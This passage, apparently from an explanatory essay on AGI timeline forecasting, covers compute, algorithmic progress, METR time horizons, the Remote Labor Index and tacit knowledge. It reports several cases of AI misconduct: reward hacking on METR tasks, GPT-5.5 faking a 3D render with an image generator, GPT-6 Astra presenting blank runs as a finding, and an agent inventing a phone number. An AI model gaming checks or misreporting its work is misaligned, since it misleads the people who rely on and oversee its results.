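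Some of the shape may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some progress in the early years. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that newer models do well on this test because developers now train them on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) measured the loss of open-weight models (which anyone can download) on web text, code and miscellaneous data. The three losses correlated strongly, which is some evidence against Ord's explanation. OpenAI's models could still differ, and its test set is small.

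The record is strong evidence that pretraining hasn't run out, though many people suspected in 2025 that it had. It is much weaker evidence that loss will keep falling by 0.156 a year, because a company can only catch up once. Short-timeline forecasters still have a reason to expect more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Long-timeline forecasters can reply that two broad indices of model capabilities, from Epoch AI and METR, have no matching break in early 2026.

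### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or writing programs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out in reply to OpenAI that pretraining loss leaves this stage out. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures, which show loss alongside an index that combines many benchmarks.

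| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored 15 to 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. OpenAI put much more into pretraining GPT-4.5, which scored only ten points above GPT-4o. The table shows that a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4o and o3. It doesn't include costs, so it can't show which method gave more for the money.

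Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without any improvement in loss by fitting a line to data from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The line predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress came from sources other than lower loss, mainly reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to the leading closed models.

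Timelines depend heavily on whether reinforcement learning gave a one-off boost. When it takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can triple it by spending only 2% more overall. When it takes up half, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, therefore expected the rapid growth in this kind of training to last not much more than another year. In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist argued, on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once. OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch's index in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, that could explain the second speed-up without AI systems contributing to AI research.

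However, the faster progress has so far continued, even though its cause was a one-off. nostalgebraist describes each company's progress as a steady line at the new, steeper rate. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would last, and often made forecasts about halfway between the old and new rates. The trend did last, and roughly half of those forecasts turned out too slow. Todd had also predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for running agents would all keep yielding gains through 2028, and so far they have.

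But the gains aren't uniform. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures and found an acceleration on three. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If developers mostly get the abilities they train for, one would expect this unevenness, which fits the long-timeline view better than a general rise in intelligence would.

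Unlike training, longer thinking at run time costs money on every question. It raises scores without lowering the loss. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, and that this could explain why the capability indices rose steadily while OpenAI's loss was flat and then fell sharply. On that account, the gains came first from longer thinking and then from pretraining. A forecaster with short timelines would take this as a sign that when one source of gains slows, another tends to be available, though two sources are weak evidence of a pattern.

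If progress depends on spending ever more on each answer, it should slow once an AI costs as much as the person it replaces. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, disputes that premise in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. One reader there proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can complete. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls each year by a factor closer to 10 than to 1,000, even after counting the extra tokens that reasoning models produce. If costs fall tenfold a year, a system that costs 50 times as much as a human worker would reach the expert panel's limit of five times a worker's cost within a year. Run-time costs could therefore delay AGI under the panel's definition,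 but probably not by decades.

### Separating compute from algorithms

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute. Forecasters often multiply the growth in compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute", so using four times as many chips with algorithms that are three times as efficient counts as twelve times the effective compute.

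*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a bit under a threefold improvement a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the improvement was fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch's figure is for training, Amodei's is a guess, and Gundlach and colleagues based theirs on the price of running open models, adjusted for the falling price of hardware.

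*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish new models, so the paper uses a statistical model to place many benchmarks and AI models on a single scale, then compares how much compute earlier and later models needed to reach the same level. The method makes no assumption about how ability grows with time or compute. A hundredfold reduction from algorithms alone would take 2.6 years at sixfold a year and 4.2 years at threefold.

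Kaplan's statement of 4 December suggests that even the higher estimates of algorithmic progress could be too low. He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is at most about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Forecasters who overestimate a new model's compute will attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms.

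This weakens one argument for long timelines, that progress must slow sharply once companies can't keep multiplying the size of their training runs. But Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to find better algorithms, and a company with small training runs may still use a huge number of chips on experiments.

Erdil has argued for some time that algorithmic gains depend on compute in this way. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* summarises the claim that each major advance so far, such as attention (the mechanism at the core of today's language models), took between 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-days of experiments. A company with 100,000 chips could run even the largest of these sets of experiments in a day. This doesn't settle whether algorithmic gains depend on compute, because researchers also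 spend compute on ideas that fail, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The best test would be to hold a leading company's total compute fixed for several years and see whether its algorithms kept improving. No company has done this, so the historical rate of algorithmic progress comes entirely from a period when compute was growing fast.

The table below shows how many years various increases in effective compute would take. The growth rates are illustrative. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows to half its usual multiple because compute has stopped growing.

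| Increase needed for AGI | Compute ×4 and algorithms ×3 a year | Compute fixed, algorithms ×3 a year | Compute fixed, algorithms ×1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.9 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 10,000 times | 3.7 | 8.4 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 13 | 34 |

If both inputs keep growing, even a millionfold increase takes less than six years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore think that growth in the inputs will slow, or that the missing abilities don't come from effective compute at all. Short-timeline forecasters who expect a hundredfold increase to be enough depend much less on growth in compute, but even their dates would slip by most of a decade if algorithmic progress slowed as in the last column. Kokotajlo expects AI to prevent that slowdown by doing the research itself, while Erdil thinks AI would soon run short of compute for experiments.

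## Whether test results carry over to real work

Most evidence that AI is improving comes from tests, so forecasters have to decide what higher scores mean for an AI's ability to do a job. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road has high construct validity as a test of whether someone knows the rules, but low validity as a test of whether they can drive. Both camps expect AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they disagree about how well those benchmarks measure the ability to do a job.

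### How a benchmark can mislead in both directions

A benchmark needs tasks with exact instructions and a program that can check the answers. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that reinforcement learning needs the same two things, so developers can also train a model on any task that meets these requirements. Harbor, a leading platform for running such tests, is also a training platform. Even a model that has never seen the test questions may have practised on very similar ones.

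Most jobs involve messier tasks than AI benchmarks do. A task is messy when the instructions leave things out, the situation changes partway through, the outcome depends on other people, or no program can check whether the result is good. Many of the fixes that AI agents write for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, pass the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would reject them.

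Benchmarks can also make AI look less capable than it is. Averaging over hundreds of tasks is only affordable if each attempt is cheap, and some of what AI can do is expensive to bring out. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run) that could compile the Linux kernel. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks that expensive would cost millions of dollars to run. Agents on web benchmarks also fail when they are blocked by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, even if they could have done the rest of the task.

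### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express test results in terms of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon does not measure how long the AI works, which is usually several times less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times people on tasks and then tests AI on them. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. The AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers examine suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model passes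 the automatic check without doing the assigned task.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

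Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's figures for the best public models in early 2026 as a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. Success therefore rose from 50% to 80% when tasks were eight times shorter, which gives b = 2/3. On that curve, a model would succeed at 95% of ten-minute tasks and 31% of 40-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about 44 seconds. Nobody has checked the 44-second extrapolation. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Still, someone who needs work to be right 99% of the time will find such a model much less useful than its 12-hour horizon suggests.

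The trend has sped up. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

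Time horizons have grown faster than even well-informed people expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizon is now roughly 40 hours, or a work week. If the 80% horizon is still an eighth of that, it is about five hours and, at the current pace, will reach eight in under three months. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030.

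The exact values are not very reliable. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the January task set had few tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection to the steadiness of the trend. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve and adds only models likely to advance the frontier, each additional task solved will tend to continue the straight line. That is a good reason not to be impressed by how straight the line is. But the assumption can't make a model solve a longer task, and the doubling time has fallen by almost half despite it.

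Equal steps on the chart also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the curve on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but not the growth in 2026, because the best models were already well past 30 minutes by then.

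### What METR found on messier tasks

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. All of METR's tasks are also self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a contractor. An experienced employee already knows a great deal about the project, and some of that knowledge might be hard to train into a model because nobody has written it down.

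To measure how much messiness matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as irreversible mistakes and an environment that changes during the task. They found that models did much worse on messier tasks, but that success rates rose at about the same pace on messier and cleaner tasks. This is some of the best early evidence that messiness delays AI without stopping it. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, so the study didn't cover work as messy as writing a good research paper, which would score at least 9.

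METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. In November, METR credited AI with the ability to do a work week of programming, but its update that month also added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of the results useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

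### ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index

Some tests are meant to be hard to train for. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, where it must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

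GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already scored 99.9% that way. The software company MindStudio explains that the adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as products like ChatGPT may normally do. The 30 points that GPT-6.2 Astra missed on the standard set-up therefore depended on how the model was connected to the test. MindStudio also objects that OpenAI's launch chart compared GPT-6 Astra's score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. ARC Prize called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning, but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence.

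The Remote Labor Index is much closer to paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 99 projects.

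Part of the rise to 15.8% came from better set-ups. The Center for AI Safety had begun running each model in the coding agent that customers use, with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own output. Poor set-ups probably caused some of the 2025 failures that looked like inability, though nobody has published a run that separates the two.

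The grading shows why messy work is hard to score automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with the human judges on earlier models. It scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had produced a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and faked the realistic picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and using such software is still among the things agents do worst.

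The time a project takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for models on the index. Success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. The models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but took minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a 40-hour horizon in software carries over to a 40-hour freelance project. METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

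### Epoch AI's own work and the CRUX experiments

Epoch AI gave AI models some of its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to AI. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those blank results as a key finding about the models' abilities.

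Three weeks later, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) scored Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% on Epoch's work. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so the index did not reflect this 17-point difference. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but none of the six models in the study met the employee standard on any task.

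That last result is less damning than it sounds. Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that step, so a task drops out of the study once AI can do it. An all-or-nothing standard also hides progress. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently. At 82% per requirement, it would pass the whole task about 2% of the time. At 95% it would pass 36% of the time, and at 99% it would pass 82% of the time. A similar test in June by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, fits this pattern. It gave models thousands of disorganised files and competing demands from several stakeholders, and the best model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. The requirements aren't really independent, though. Hong and colleagues suspect that models pick up the easy points first, in which case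 the last 18% could take much longer than the first 82%.

Kapoor and colleagues favour what they call open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one long task in a real setting, step in if it meets an incidental obstacle, and read the records of what it did. CRUX, a group of 17 researchers that includes Kapoor and Narayanan, runs these evaluations regularly and has since begun testing agents on AI research.

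In its first experiment, CRUX asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was meant to be easy, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agent could handle certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review process it didn't control. They spent about eight hours setting up its computer and accounts and did two dry runs. The agent then built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

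It needed one avoidable intervention, when it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers and left a non-working sound switch in the app. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on an agent that checked every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

This run would probably have counted as a failure on a benchmark because of the missing login details, though a journalist could fairly have reported it as a success. Kapoor and colleagues thought it close enough to full automation to warn Apple four weeks before publishing. Nobody can tell from a single run how often another attempt would work. Open-world evaluations are much better at showing that something has become possible than at measuring a trend, and they are too few and too varied for comparing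 models.

Repeated experiments give a rough idea of whether AI is getting better at real work. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop, and in one phase it lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, hallucination and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit each week, though staff at the Wall Street Journal still persuaded it to give everything away.

### A durable gap or a lag

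Long-timeline forecasters tend to expect the gap between test results and real work to last. They think developers will keep improving whatever they can specify and check, but that most of what makes a good employee can't be specified or checked. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this case with data from inside AI companies. It compares the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length expected from their benchmark scores. The expected length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The paper also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

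Forecasters with short timelines think performance on real work only lags behind performance on tests. If real-work horizons double as often as test horizons, even a large gap between the two amounts to a fixed delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take a year and a half at the current pace.

| Comparison | Test horizon divided by real-work horizon | Delay if both double every 3.6 months |
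|---|---|---|
| METR's work week against OpenAI's research tasks, about 50% success | 13 | 13 months |
| Same models, OpenAI's work, 80% success | 33 | 18 months |
| Same models, Google's work, 80% success | 41 | 19 months |
| Best model on 1 September, OpenAI's work, 80% success | 133 | 25 months |

The first row is a rough estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how well the company's agents do on its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, which suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours. Success varied widely by task, since agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The other rows use Naam's ratios, which rely on horizons reconstructed from Epoch's benchmark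 index because METR hadn't measured them directly.

The 80% rows probably overstate the gap. Naam mentions the objection that some of the tasks people give AI at work are impossible. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve fitted above, that would make the 80% horizon one-eighth as long with no change in the model's ability. Impossible tasks would shorten a 50% horizon much less, which may partly explain why the first row shows a smaller gap.

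The Remote Labor Index rose as scores on other benchmarks approached their maximum, which would be unlikely if the gap between test results and performance were lasting for all real work. The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, rose from 0.026 in October 2025 (a score of 2.5%) to 0.19 around June 2026 and 0.70 in November, growing about 30% a month in both periods. If that continued, the score would reach 80% around the middle of 2027 and 95% near the end of that year. Three scores from changing set-ups are a weak basis for a forecast, and companies have reason to train for a version of the index that they advertise at launches. But a forecaster who cited the 2.5% score as evidence for a late date should have moved that date earlier by now.

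Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, with the odds of success at least doubling every month on average. Performance therefore improved faster on puzzles than on paid work, as one would expect if gains on real work lag behind gains on tests. Epoch's study is harder to interpret, because Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between two closely spaced releases while OpenAI's gained none. OpenAI's internal figures support Naam's view, at least over the four months they cover.

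The gap between test results and real work looks like a lag for work that a client can commission with a written brief and judge by the result. Such work makes up a lot of the economy but falls well short of the panel's definition of AGI, which includes every mainly non-physical occupation. The evidence for a lasting gap is stronger for planning research, choosing what matters in a set of results, or inventing a good test, though there is much less of it. METR has published only one result for AI-designed evaluations, a score of zero, and one score can't show whether the gap is closing.

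## Tacit knowledge and tasks that are hard to check

Researchers mostly learn from other researchers how to tell which results matter, and few could write down how they do it. Many long-timeline forecasters expect a lack of such skills to hold AI back for a long time, because developers have no text that teaches them and no program that can grade them.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

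Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully state. In the classic account, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observes that a cyclist can keep their balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they do it. The cyclist relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and concentrating on the movements spoils the performance. Researchers can study the movements and describe some of them, but a learner who has mastered each one separately still has to discover how to combine them.

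Polanyi's workplace example is medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi considers this knowledge useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. A teacher's instructions help only if the student can fill in what the instructions leave out. Office work depends on similar knowledge. An experienced account manager may know that one client's "no rush" means "today", without remembering how they learned it.

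### From unwritten skills to late dates

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to arrive late. Language models learn mainly from text, but much of what makes people good at their jobs is unwritten, including how each workplace does things. Companies keep some of the written knowledge secret, and privacy rules protect more of it.

Developers can make up for missing text by having the AI practice, but only if something grades its attempts. A program can check whether the AI succeeded at a verifiable task, while an open-ended task has to be judged by someone who knows the field. Second Thoughts compares AlphaZero, a chess program that became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's driverless cars, which took about 20 years. A chess program can check immediately who won, while Waymo had to test each version in field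 trials. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports more than half a million rides a week, so the slow method works. But in November, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

If AI has to practise in the real world, each occupation needs its own data. This is called "last-mile" data, by analogy with parcel delivery, where the final stretch to each door costs the most. The hospital software company Epic had a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal validation, but in actual hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. As Narayanan says in his exchange with Cotra, AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only inside real organisations doing real tasks. Mistakes there can be expensive. People are more willing to let AI practise on research reports, where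 a poor result wastes a few minutes, than on shopping, where a mistake wastes money.

If most occupations are like this, no laboratory can finish building a general worker on its own. The length of the delay depends on why the data is hard to get. Suppose an occupation needs 10,000 graded attempts, and each takes an expert two days to grade at $1,000 a day. The grading would cost $20 million, and 200 experts could finish it in 100 working days. Grading for 1,000 such occupations would cost $20 billion, much less than each of the largest technology companies spends on data centres in a year. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the cost of grading alone won't delay AGI by decades. Slow results could, because if it takes a year to learn whether a decision was good, ten rounds of learning from such decisions take ten years, however much a company spends.

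### AGI as a property of the world

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the obstacle is more than a shortage of data, because AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, they argue that OpenAI's 2018 definition, under which AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world at least as much as it describes an AI system. For example, a medical researcher's job can involve large experiments on people. Society won't let AI run those on its own, so no AI can replace the researcher, however capable it is. They also doubt that anyone could simulate a workplace well enough to test in a laboratory whether AI can do the work. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI can't remove external limits by improving its own design.

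The medical example concerns permission and is weak evidence about ability, since a surgeon barred from operating still knows how to operate. Forecasters with short timelines can concede the point and forecast when AI could do the job if people allowed it to. The claim that AI can't acquire the ability without feedback from the world matters more because, if true, it would delay AGI under almost any definition. In the joint essay for Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

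### Moravec's paradox

Erdil used to rely on a different argument for a late date. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement (recounted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). As an example, Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. The usual explanation is that seeing a cat feels easy only because our brains are so good at it. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, but very little time to improve abstract reasoning.

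Erdil thought the same applied to common sense and to agency, roughly the ability to pursue a goal through a long series of actions. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the page for a podcast with Erdil, describes both as still difficult for AI despite its progress in reasoning. If so, we can infer little from a gold medal in mathematics about when AI will be able to run an office. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years, or around 2045, for when remote work will be fully automated.

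Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is now about the software-only singularity. In November 2026, Erdil told Patel that he expected AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Under Moravec's paradox, folding laundry is the sort of task AI should master late.

Narayanan, who also expects slow progress, rejects the paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it and that it mostly reflects what AI researchers choose to work on. They have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or far too hard for both, so the tasks they do study can make it look as if whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. Language models also don't fit the pattern, because they could hold a fluent conversation before they could reliably multiply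 long numbers without a calculator. The paradox is a fair warning against judging AI by what people find difficult, but it is a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Learning skills nobody has described

Short-timeline forecasters reply that nobody needs to describe a skill to a model if it is trained on enough examples. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recalls a 2013 forecast that computerisation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Models that learn from raw data made that assumption obsolete. Face recognition, one of Polanyi's own examples, now supports the reply. He argued that we recognise faces without being able to say how, and that almost any description of a person would fit millions of others. Software now recognises faces after training on photographs, without anyone specifying which features to use.

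Faces are a favourable case because a photograph contains everything the software needs. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some brain functions strongly shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These include metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and switching flexibly between approaches. For instance, researchers rarely mention in a published paper that they dropped a promising idea after six weeks, or why. A model trained on a million papers could therefore learn to imitate research writing without learning when to give up on an idea.

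Recordings of people at work would fill some of these gaps, and simulations could let AI practise without harming anyone. One reader of the Asterisk essay objected that the world is already full of sensors, deployed AI systems and records of human behaviour, so feedback may not be scarce. Cotra worries that AI companies could build a very general, adaptable system almost entirely through internal use and simulated environments, and surprise everyone else when they release it. This is most plausible for work that resembles what AI companies do. An AI trained in a simulated hospital ward, for example, can learn from it only what the designers know about wards.

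Skills may also transfer between domains. This is the most important reply because transfer would reduce the last-mile data that each occupation needs. Second Thoughts mentions that a superhuman programmer might have developed general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work quickly. People outside the AI companies can't measure transfer well because, as Cotra points out, a test has to use tasks unlike those in the training data, and the companies don't disclose what that data contains.

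### Mathematics in 2026

AI has made its most spectacular progress in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A month earlier, OpenAI had published solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, had all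 expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

These results needn't change a long-timeline forecaster's view much, because proofs are about the easiest work to check, and the argument predicts that AI will do best at such work. But they do count against the simplest version of the argument. Mathematicians learn which approach to try from their supervisors and from years of failed attempts, and AI now has a good deal of this tacit knowledge, which mathematicians can't fully explain. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so some of the judgement there was human, but that doesn't explain what OpenAI's model did with single prompts. AlphaZero had already acquired something similar in chess. AI seems able to learn an unwritten skill if it gets enough practice with a reliable check on the result, so the long-timeline argument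 has to rest on tasks that lack such a check.

### Open-ended research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is a test of whether AI can do research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), one question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

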